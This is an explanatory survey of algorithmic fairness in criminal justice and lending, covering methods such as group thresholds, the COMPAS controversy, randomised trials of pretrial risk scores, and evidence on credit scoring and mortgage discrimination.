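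The finished system contains several of these models and picks one at random for each decision, so two identical applicants can get different answers. To avoid this, a developer can search for a single model that comes close to matching the full system, but the search becomes impractical with many groups. The method works for demographic parity and equalized odds but not for calibration or predictive parity, because those two compare people who received the same prediction, and each new model changes who those people are.

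### A threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues adjusted the thresholds without changing the model. For equal opportunity, the lender needs only one threshold per group, set so that the same share of good payers in each group gets a loan. Equalized odds is harder because the lender must also approve the same share of defaulters in each group, and one threshold per group may not achieve both.

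Their solution is to randomise. Say the lender's best threshold for group B approves 70 percent of good payers and 30 percent of defaulters. The scores are more accurate for group A, where a strict threshold approves 60 percent of good payers and 10 percent of defaulters, and a lenient one approves 80 and 50 percent. The lender approves everyone in A above the strict threshold, refuses everyone below the lenient one, and flips a coin for each person in between. On average, it approves 70 percent of A's good payers and 30 percent of its defaulters, the same rates as in B.

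A single threshold for A might have approved 75 percent of its good payers and the same 30 percent of its defaulters. The coin therefore makes decisions worse for A without improving them for B. Hardt and colleagues hoped this loss would push lenders to collect better data.

### How much accuracy is lost

The accuracy a model loses depends partly on which fairness measure it must satisfy. Suppose that the 300 people in A and 100 in B are exactly those who would repay, and that the lender can identify them perfectly. This lender already satisfies equalized odds, so it loses no accuracy. To satisfy demographic parity with the same number of loans, it would have to refuse 100 people in A who would repay and approve 100 in B who would default, and its accuracy would fall from 100 to 80 percent. Kamiran and Calders proved that a perfect predictor always loses accuracy in proportion to the gap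 it closes. With imperfect scores, closing the first part of the gap reduces accuracy less, because the lender can start by changing decisions about the people whose outcomes are least certain.

This helps to explain the results of *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020), which covers four programmes with limited capacity. Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, had too few inspectors for its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties, and El Salvador wanted to find the 10,000 students most likely to drop out. The fourth case used public data from a crowdfunding site for schools.

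In each case, Rodolfa and colleagues compared the share of people or properties in need that the programme would reach in different groups. The smallest disparity was in Kansas, where the model reached white people in need at a rate 50 percent higher than others, while in El Salvador the disparity was as large as 250 percent. They then set a separate threshold for each group using one period's data and tested the thresholds on a later period. The disparities shrank substantially, and the share of selected cases that were in need changed by no more than one percentage point. All four programmes offered help and had a fixed number of places, so the result may not apply to bail, or to a lender that has to equalise two error rates at once.

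Comparisons between methods are harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues found that their method generally matched or beat reweighing and group thresholds on four datasets, and that reweighing often left a substantial disparity. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) found that the results of such methods varied with how the data were randomly split into training and test sets, so a ranking based on one split may be partly due to chance.

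Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identified two further problems. Researchers had compared methods built on models of different quality, and had usually required group thresholds to equalize error rates exactly while allowing other methods some gap. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt first chose the group thresholds that made each fairness-adjusted model as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This "unprocessing" showed how good the underlying scores were. They then took the most accurate model on each dataset and adjusted its thresholds to allow various gaps in error rates.

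They trained 11,000 models on six datasets. At every permitted gap between groups, the most accurate model, when given a separate threshold for each group, matched or beat all the others. Those included models trained with Agarwal's method, which took about ten times as long as ordinary training. Hardt was defending a technique he had helped invent, but the code and results are public. The finding covers only tables of data such as census records, where standard models already predict about as well as the inputs allow. It may not hold for images or text.

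A fairness limit tends to reduce accuracy more when it requires near-equality between groups. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models on census incomes to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the inputs, while also limiting the gap between men and women. Tightening the limit on the simpler model cut the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes from 15.4 to 0.3 points. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high and low earners, fell from 70.7 to 59.0 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A moderate limit also reversed a different disparity. Without a limit, the model recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women by 16 points, but under the moderate limit it recognised the women more often by about 3 points. The exact figures matter less than this reversal, which also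 occurred with their second model, because the study used only one dataset with three random splits.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Developers can sometimes reduce a disparity without any of these methods, by choosing a different model that is just as accurate. Two models may each be right about 850 of 1,000 applicants but wrong about different people, so one has a gap of 12 points between groups and the other a gap of 5. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises because developers make many choices that barely affect accuracy, such as the type of model, its settings and the random sample it learns from.

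Multiplicity matters in US law because business necessity is not a complete defence to a claim of disparate impact. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need. If many equally accurate models exist, one of them may well be such an alternative, and some US lenders already search for one.

But the search for a less discriminatory model can fail. In Kansas, Rodolfa and colleagues trained a wide range of models, and every one had a significant disparity until they adjusted the thresholds. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas showed that the groups' sizes and base rates rule out some combinations of accuracy and disparity, and that finding a less discriminatory model of a given usefulness is, in the worst case, computationally intractable. An alternative that meets the firm's needs can also leave customers worse off,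 including those in the disadvantaged group. But they found that simple searches that need little computing often work well in practice, so a firm can't use the worst case as an excuse for not searching.

They also warned that it is easy to find a better model in hindsight but much harder to predict how it will perform on new people. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measurement is typically off by 2 points, independently of the others. The model with the smallest measured gap would show a gap of about 3.5 points by chance. A developer has to test the chosen model on fresh data to find out whether the improvement is real.

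### Is it legal to use separate thresholds?

Setting a separate threshold for each group did best in Cruz and Hardt's tests, but it is also the hardest method to defend in court, because different thresholds for Black and white applicants look like disparate treatment. In 1991, the US Congress prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

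Kamiran and Calders avoided group thresholds partly because they thought an organisation could be held legally accountable for "reverse discrimination". They also thought it contradictory to use a trait in order to make decisions independent of it. They cited a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that stopped insurers from charging women less than men, even though men had more accidents.

Reweighing and Agarwal's method need the protected attribute only during training. The finished model can apply one rule to everyone, which makes a disparate treatment claim harder to bring, though a claimant could still object that the developer used race to choose the weights. These methods are of little use to a lender that is not allowed to ask applicants their race, a problem Agarwal and colleagues left open. The legal risk is probably lower when the groups are not racial. Of Rodolfa's four cases,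 only the one in Kansas set thresholds by race or ethnicity. The others used neighbourhood income, whether students were old for their grade, and school poverty.

### Correcting a vendor's scores

An organisation that buys a model usually cannot retrain it, which leaves only post-processing. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested what a public college in Ontario could achieve in this position. The college uses software to predict which new students will complete their programme, and advisers contact those predicted to struggle. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records and treated it as a black box. They then applied six published corrections, some of which they had to adapt.

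Two of the corrections left the results for large groups close to what they had been. The table gives one result for each of the other four, on students the replica had not seen:

| Correction | Compared groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Women and men | Predicted success falls from 88% and 77% to 49% and 48% |
| Modification with bias scores | Women and men | Gap in recognising successful students falls from 3.5 to 0.3 points, but the share of struggling students missed rises from 56% to 84% of women and from 41% to 73% of men |
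| Reject option | International and domestic students | Gap in predicted success widens from 16 to 21 points |
| Bias mitigation | International and domestic students | Gap in predicted success widens from 16 to 20 points |

The first correction made the shares nearly equal by flagging about half of all students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term. The second correction improved the college's figures for equal opportunity but hid many more struggling students from advisers. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", in which the metrics on the dashboard converge while the errors affecting students persist or get worse.

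The reject option and bias mitigation failed because the researchers' implementations treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92 percent of them. Bias mitigation raised the share of struggling international students whom the model missed from 56 to 77 percent. When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lower predicted success, the reject option narrowed the gap to 8.6 points but missed more struggling domestic students, and bias mitigation changed nothing.

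These results are weaker evidence against post-processing in general than the name suggests. The researchers could not check how closely the replica resembled the vendor's model, and they chose the 50 percent target themselves. None of the six corrections kept the number of flagged students fixed while equalising the share of struggling students reached in each group. Rodolfa and colleagues did the equivalent in Kansas with almost no loss of accuracy, and their method needs only scores, group labels and past outcomes, all of which the college had. The method would not fix the outcome label, which counts students who transfer elsewhere as unsuccessful, along with those who failed and those who ran out of money, although an adviser would need to help each of them differently or not at all.

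## What happened when risk scores entered criminal justice?

American judges use risk scores mainly when deciding whether to release defendants before trial and when sentencing. Before trial, no court has found the defendant guilty, and the judge weighs the chance that he will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The judge can release him on a promise to return, set cash bail, impose conditions such as monitoring, or sometimes order detention.

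The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used pretrial tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Its nine inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history, mainly past convictions and missed court dates. It uses neither race nor sex. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these scores into a recommendation, which the judge may follow or ignore.

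"High risk" has no fixed meaning. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, cites a study in which the predicted chance of re-arrest for people labeled "high risk" ranged from 10 to 42 percent, depending on the tool. Under its guidelines, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) should not be used to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, used it that way for the people with the highest scores after adopting it in 2015.

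COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of recidivism, meaning reoffending, and separately on their risk of violent recidivism. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Its 137 questions cover much more than the defendant's record. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* cites questions about whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company that makes COMPAS, keeps the calculation secret.

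### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. Reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial. They matched these people to later criminal records by name and date of birth, and found wrong matches in about 4 percent of a sample of 400. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

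For the error rates, ProPublica used 7,214 people and treated both medium and high scores as a prediction of re-arrest.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but scored medium or high (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| New arrest, but scored low (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Scored medium or high, and had a new arrest (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
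| Scored low, and had a new arrest | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged. Northpointe's defence relied on the last two rows. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether the defendant will be re-arrested, and a given score meant about the same chance of re-arrest for both races. In this sample, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white ones had a new arrest. When base rates differ this much, an imperfect score cannot equalise both sets of figures.

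Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalysed the data for 5,278 Black and white defendants. They applied a test from educational and psychological testing, close to the one Cleary had used on the SAT, which asks whether the same score predicts the same outcome in both groups. It largely did:

| COMPAS band | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
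|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

They also objected that ProPublica had merged the medium and high bands. When they counted only high scores as a prediction of re-arrest, the false positive rates fell to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white ones. The gap narrowed from 20 percentage points to 9, but Black defendants with no new arrest were now almost three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, up from about twice as likely. The disparity therefore did not come from ProPublica's choice of cutoff.

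Flores and colleagues objected more convincingly that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed them for people on probation or parole. But Broward County also used the scales on people awaiting trial, so the objection applies to the county too.

Three years later, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that both sides had relied on faulty data. ProPublica's records ended in April 2016, so a two-year follow-up should have included only people scored before April 2014, but ProPublica applied this cut-off only to people with no new arrest. Someone scored in October 2014 was therefore included if re-arrested and left out if not. The error added 998 recidivists to the data and raised the two-year re-arrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent.

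| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding still held, because all 998 extra people had a new arrest and so did not affect the false positive rates. But COMPAS looked worse for defendants of both races. In the corrected data, 48 percent of the people it flagged had no new arrest, compared with 39 percent in the faulty file. Northpointe had also missed the mistake, as had Flores and colleagues.

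The dispute over race overshadowed a clearer failure of calibration between men and women. In ProPublica's data, 61.2 percent of men with high scores were arrested again within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women with high scores. Northpointe sold a separate version of the tool for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### Lay people and a two-variable formula

Courts adopted these tools because they believed the tools predict better than people do. Dressel and Farid tested this in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They paid 400 people online to each read short descriptions of 50 Broward defendants, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. Participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each guess whether they were right. They were right 62 percent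 of the time, while COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time.

Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. The vendor, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items describe a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. This corrects the description of COMPAS but does not explain why a secret commercial formula was no more accurate than one simple enough to work out by hand.

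Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and got nearly the same result, with accuracy of 64 percent for people and 65 percent for COMPAS. They then withheld feedback from some participants, because judges rarely learn how their predictions turned out. They also used three more datasets with lower rates of reoffending, two of which included more details about each person.

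When 11 percent of defendants had a new arrest for a violent crime, COMPAS was right 89 percent of the time, the same accuracy as predicting that nobody would be re-arrested. Participants who got feedback were right 83 percent of the time, and those who didn't were right 60 percent of the time. Participants did worse than COMPAS because they kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare re-arrest was.

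A fairer test is how well people identify the riskiest defendants. In one dataset, the half whom participants ranked as riskiest included 58 percent of those who returned to prison, barely better than chance. The half with the highest scores on an established tool, the LSI-R, included 74 percent. Lin and colleagues therefore showed that the original result depended on unusually easy conditions. But their participants were not judges, and the study does not contradict the finding about the two-variable formula.

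### Eric Loomis and the secret score

In the same year as ProPublica's report, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge may use a score that the defendant cannot examine. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison.

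In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis argued that the court's use of a risk score at his sentencing violated his right to due process. He said he could not check whether the score was accurate because Northpointe, the tool's developer, treated its method as a trade secret. He also objected that the score described people like him rather than him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account.

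The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check his answers and the public records behind the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It accepted the use of sex because this made the predictions more accurate. The Broward figures for men and women show why including sex might have this effect. But the court barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required written warnings on any report containing the scores. The warnings must state, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders too high. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

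The ruling lets defendants correct a wrong entry but not challenge the weight it carries. If COMPAS counts a man's youth heavily against him, his lawyer can confirm his date of birth but cannot show that the penalty is excessive. The warnings are also of little help to judges, because they give reasons to distrust a score but do not indicate how much to discount it.

### What an arrest record measures

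Both sides in the COMPAS dispute judged the scores against arrests, but courts want to predict crime. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 400 in each group reoffend. If police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first group and 30 percent in the second, the records will show 200 recidivists in the first and 120 in the second. A tool that predicts these arrests perfectly will rate the first group as two-thirds riskier, although both groups reoffended at the same rate. Northpointe's defence and ProPublica's error rates both rely on arrests, so neither can reveal this label bias.

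Bao and colleagues describe several versions of this problem. Arrests for violent crime are often considered a more reliable measure, but the chance that a violent offence leads to an arrest also varies with race. A missed court date may mean that the defendant fled, but people also miss court because of work, childcare or transport. The inputs to risk scores have similar problems. Sandra Mayson, a law professor and former public defender in New Orleans, recalled that three past arrests were a bad sign in a white man's record there. They meant little in a Black man's, she said, because police arrested Black men "all the time for trivial things".

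Developers also know only what happened to defendants whom courts released. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), Northpointe built its pretrial scale from data on 2,831 felony defendants in one Michigan county, all released, most under supervision. The data could not show how defendants who stayed in jail would have behaved if released, or whether the formula would work in Florida.

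For these reasons, Bao and colleagues warn researchers against using the Broward file as a benchmark, a standard dataset for comparing methods. The labels are unreliable and the file doesn't record how a judge would respond to new scores, so a technique that narrows a gap in the file may not reduce injustice in the courts. Researchers have continued to use the file. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but still reports COMPAS results so that readers can compare them with earlier work. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also uses COMPAS as its case study.

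### What judges did with the scores

The strongest evidence that algorithms could improve bail came from a simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors used data on several hundred thousand New York City defendants to train a model to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York law let judges consider. The data showed only whether released defendants missed court, but the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar people. The researchers therefore started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, simulated jailing those the model rated riskiest until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results with that judge's. They estimated that the model could cut missed appearances by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut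 jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more missed appearances.

These estimates assume that the model makes the decision, but in practice a judge does. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million cases and found that judges changed the bail they set considerably, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for different trends across regions.

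In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright used the same reform to study who benefited from judges' discretion. Judges were more likely to override the default of release without cash bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same risk level, so people with the same risk level can still receive unequal decisions. Bao and colleagues caution that researchers do not yet know how much such overrides add to the racial gap in detention.

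Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac examined sentencing in Virginia, where legislators wanted to divert the lowest-risk 25 percent of non-violent offenders who would otherwise go to prison or jail. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that recidivism fell. Part of the reason was that judges tend to be lenient with young people, whom they consider less to blame, even though young people reoffend more often and so have high scores. A judge who does this may predict risk correctly but want the sentence to reflect more than risk, so simulations can overstate how badly judges predict.

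The observational studies had to separate the effects of the scores from those of everything else that changed at the same time. Imai and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. In the first 1,891 cases, judges released 74.4 percent of defendants without cash bail when they saw the PSA and 74.8 percent when they did not. The scores also had no substantial effect on racial differences. There were hints that judges became more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, but the trial included only 400 women.

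Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the PSA did not make judges' cash-bail decisions more accurate either. Replacing the judge with the PSA or with a large language model made the decisions less accurate. The study made a different comparison from that of Lin and colleagues, whose findings it seems to contradict. Lin's participants were lay people with a short description, while the Dane County judges had a police affidavit and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

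A trial of this kind can also underestimate the effect of a score. A judge who sees the PSA in half the cases may learn to guess it in the other half, which would make the two groups of decisions more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how such design choices can bias the results.

A larger trial in four Utah counties suggests the opposite. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports 9,855 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the PSA. By its counts, judges released 23.6 percent of defendants without cash bail when they saw it and 18.3 percent when they did not, a difference much too large to be due to chance. About 17 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second were arrested again within two years, a gap that chance could easily explain.

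The Utah judges had more room to change because they were far harsher than the PSA, which recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases. In Dane County, most defendants were already released without cash bail. The Utah judges also decided from paper files without a hearing, so the score may have influenced them more. Even so, they followed only 28 percent of the PSA's recommendations to release someone without cash bail.

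### Reform or abolition

Supporters of risk scores compare them with judges who have no score. Flores and colleagues argue that the justice system may already be biased, and that a tested tool could make it less so. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* adds that people wrongly expect anyone who was recently violent to be violent again, when most are not, and that a valid score can correct this mistake. The participants in Lin's experiments made a similar one. Reformers propose publishing the formulas, testing them locally, excluding minor arrests and monitoring how judges respond.

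Critics compare the scores with a system that detains far fewer people. In 2018 more than 100 civil rights and community organisations signed a statement opposing pretrial risk assessment. They feared it would make detention based on biased arrest records look scientific. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted the tools for years, withdrew its support. That same year, California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. The bail industry campaigned against the law, and so did some civil rights groups, even though they wanted to abolish cash bail.

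In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson agrees with critics that risk scores reproduce racial inequality but opposes abolishing them. Any prediction relies on the past, so where the past was racially unequal, the prediction will be too. This applies to a judge's intuition as much as to a formula, and abolishing the formula would only make the problem harder to see. Mayson would therefore use risk assessment to decide who needs support, and rely less on detention as the response to high risk.

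*Triage Score* makes a related objection that applies even to an accurate and unbiased tool. A score estimates the risk if the court releases someone without cash bail, but not how bail would change that risk. Suppose two defendants each have a 30 percent risk of a new arrest, and cash bail would reduce it to 10 percent for one but have no effect on the other. They get the same score, although bail protects the public only in the first case. Bail may even raise the risk for some defendants. Imai and colleagues propose scoring the consequences of each possible decision, but they have not built such a tool.

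In the field, risk scores have not emptied the jails, as some reformers hoped, though in Utah they did lead to more releases. The two trials also give no sign that scores sharply worsened racial disparities, as critics claimed. The case for abolishing scores is stronger where a score leads to detention than where judges use it to release people they would otherwise have jailed. Some remedies for missed court dates, such as the text-message reminders and childcare at court that Bao and colleagues mention, need no prediction.

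### Where the tools stand

Dozens of US jurisdictions were still giving judges scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in June 2026. A 2018 federal law made risk assessment central to deciding which federal prisoners can earn early release, but no national law governs how state courts use such tools.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that estimate a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It still allows systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity. A score built mostly on past convictions could therefore remain legal, though the Act classes many such tools as high-risk and subjects them to extra requirements.

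The ban does not apply in Britain, where the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed in April 2025 that the Ministry of Justice had been studying how to predict homicide. The ministry had worked with the Home Office and police forces on the study, first called the Homicide Prediction Project and later renamed "Sharing data to improve risk assessment". According to documents Statewatch obtained, Greater Manchester Police supplied data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch said these included victims and others with no convictions, and that the data covered mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry replied that it had used data only on people with at least one conviction, and that the project was purely for research.

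Homicide is so rare that even a very good predictor would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 people in such a database will kill someone. A model that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others will flag about 1,009 people, about 1,000 of them wrongly.

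## What happened when algorithms came to decide on credit?

Lenders relied on statistical formulas long before courts did. An American bank usually starts with a credit score, which another company calculates. It then combines the score with the applicant's income, deposit and other details to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. Over the past decade or so, online lenders have automated more of that decision, and some have replaced simple formulas with machine learning.

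### From credit file to interest rate

A credit score summarizes a credit file, the record that a bureau such as TransUnion keeps of someone's loans, balances and late payments. To build a score, a developer takes a large sample of old files, marks everyone who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next two years, and fits a formula that separates them from the others. FICO, the company behind the best-known American score, bases about 35 percent of it on payment history and 30 percent on the amounts owed. The remainder depends on the length of the credit history, recent applications and the mix of accounts. The score does not use income or race as an input.

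The formula produces odds, which the developer converts into points. On a hypothetical scale, a score of 600 might mean that ten people keep up with their payments for every one who falls seriously behind, with every additional 40 points doubling those odds. Someone with a score of 680 would then have odds of 40 to 1, or a 2.4 percent chance of falling seriously behind, compared with 9.1 percent at 600.

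As with detained defendants, nobody sees whether refused applicants would have repaid, but people who are refused one loan often have others. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used refused mortgage applicants' records on other debts, such as car loans, as a stand-in for how they would have repaid the mortgage. Among approved applicants, default on other debts was highly correlated with default on the mortgage. They also used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well they serve their local communities. The extra borrowers' records show how borderline applicants repay.

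Lending also differs from bail because approved borrowers can be charged different interest rates. Someone who borrows $20,000 over five years pays about $406 a month at 8 percent interest and $465 at 14 percent, or roughly $3,600 more in total. Two groups with the same approval rate can therefore get very different terms. Higher payments are also harder to keep up, so a lender that overestimates a borrower's risk and charges a higher rate can make default more likely.

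### Online lenders and loan officers

Outsiders struggle to tell whether a lender overcharges a group, because they rarely know everything the lender knew about each borrower's risk. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoided this problem by studying American mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, guarantee against default, so the lender doesn't bear that risk. The companies' fee depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers fall in the same cell of the fee table and one pays a higher rate, the lender can't justify the difference by the risk of default.

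Black and Latino borrowers paid significantly more, especially in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The same was true of mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. Bartlett and colleagues put the total cost at more than $450 million a year. Online lenders had about the same price gaps as other lenders on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed. On FHA loans, their gaps were smaller for mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019.

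In an earlier version of the paper, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated that lenders rejected between 0.74 and 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015 because of discrimination, but they found no discrimination in online lenders' approvals. They also estimated that minority borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest on home-purchase loans, or about $240 in the first year of a $300,000 mortgage. A program without data on race can still produce such a gap if it charges more to people who are unlikely to compare offers or who live where few lenders compete.

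Other economists think these gaps are smaller than they look. American borrowers can pay "points", an upfront fee that buys a lower interest rate. Hollier (2020), in *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown*, reported on research at the Federal Reserve in which Black and Hispanic borrowers had rates 2 to 3 basis points higher than white borrowers but also paid fewer points, which offset the difference. These borrowers may have preferred to pay less upfront and slightly more each month.

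Discount points, which borrowers pay upfront for a lower interest rate, cannot explain refusals. *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used newer federal data with more detail on applicants' finances. It estimated that lenders were 2.9 percentage points more likely to refuse Black applicants than white ones, 2.2 points more likely to refuse Asian applicants and 1.5 points more likely to refuse Latino applicants. These gaps are large relative to the sample's overall refusal rate of 3.8 percent.

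Mortgage rate disparities were also larger before online lenders had much of the market. *Racial and Ethnic Mortgage Rate Disparities*, from the FHFA, the federal agency that oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, compares the rates paid by similarly qualified borrowers in different neighbourhoods. The gap in rates between mostly Black and Hispanic areas and mostly white ones peaked in 2004, at 19 basis points for home purchases and 23 for refinancing, and fell sharply in 2023.

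The best evidence that automation can help comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, through which the US government guaranteed loans to small businesses during the pandemic. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in places with more racial animus. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. Because the lenders bore no credit risk, the study measures the effect of removing staff from the process, not the effect of using a better model to predict default.

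### Who gains from better predictions?

*Predictably Unequal?*, by Andreas Fuster and three co-authors, examined the effect of using a better model to predict default, using data on about 10 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. It compared a logit model, the traditional kind of formula, with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Neither model used race. The random forest lowered the predicted risk of about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers but only about 50 percent of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

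The random forest may have inferred borrowers' race from combinations of permitted inputs, or it may simply have described risk in more detail. Suppose a traditional model gives 1,000 borrowers a 5 percent risk of default. A more flexible model splits them into 600 with steady incomes and large deposits, who default at a rate of 3 percent, and 400 others, who default at 8 percent. If a larger share of white borrowers than of Black borrowers is in the safer group, white borrowers gain more from the new model, even if it has learned nothing about race. Fuster and colleagues found that this flexibility explained most of the effect, so removing proxies for race would do little to prevent it.

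They also simulated a lending market. With machine learning, lenders approved more applicants from disadvantaged groups, but the differences in interest rates between groups grew. A regulator who checked only approvals would miss the growing differences in rates. However, the simulation used data only from people who had already received a mortgage, so its predictions for refused applicants assume that they would repay as similar approved applicants did.

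### Thin files

A more sophisticated model can't recover information that was never in the credit file. Blattner and Nelson combined credit records on 50 million anonymous consumers with property records and marketing data. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used score, on people who had applied for mortgages. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen person who repaid. AUC was 7 to 9 percent lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others. The score was noisier for these groups, meaning its errors were larger but could go in either direction.

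Noise hurts good applicants because a careful lender gives less weight to a score it can't trust. Suppose the average score in each of two groups is 650 and a lender requires 700. In the first group, 80 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences in risk, so the lender treats a score of 750 as 650 + 0.8 × 100, or 730, and approves the loan. In the second group only 45 percent does, so the lender treats the same 750 as 695 and refuses. The noise in the second group is about 2.2 times as large as in the first, which matches Blattner and Nelson's estimate for minority applicants compared with others. The lender doesn't need to know anyone's race to do this, because it can see how little is in the file. (Weak applicants benefit from noise, since a score of 550 counts as 570 in the first group and 605 in the second.)

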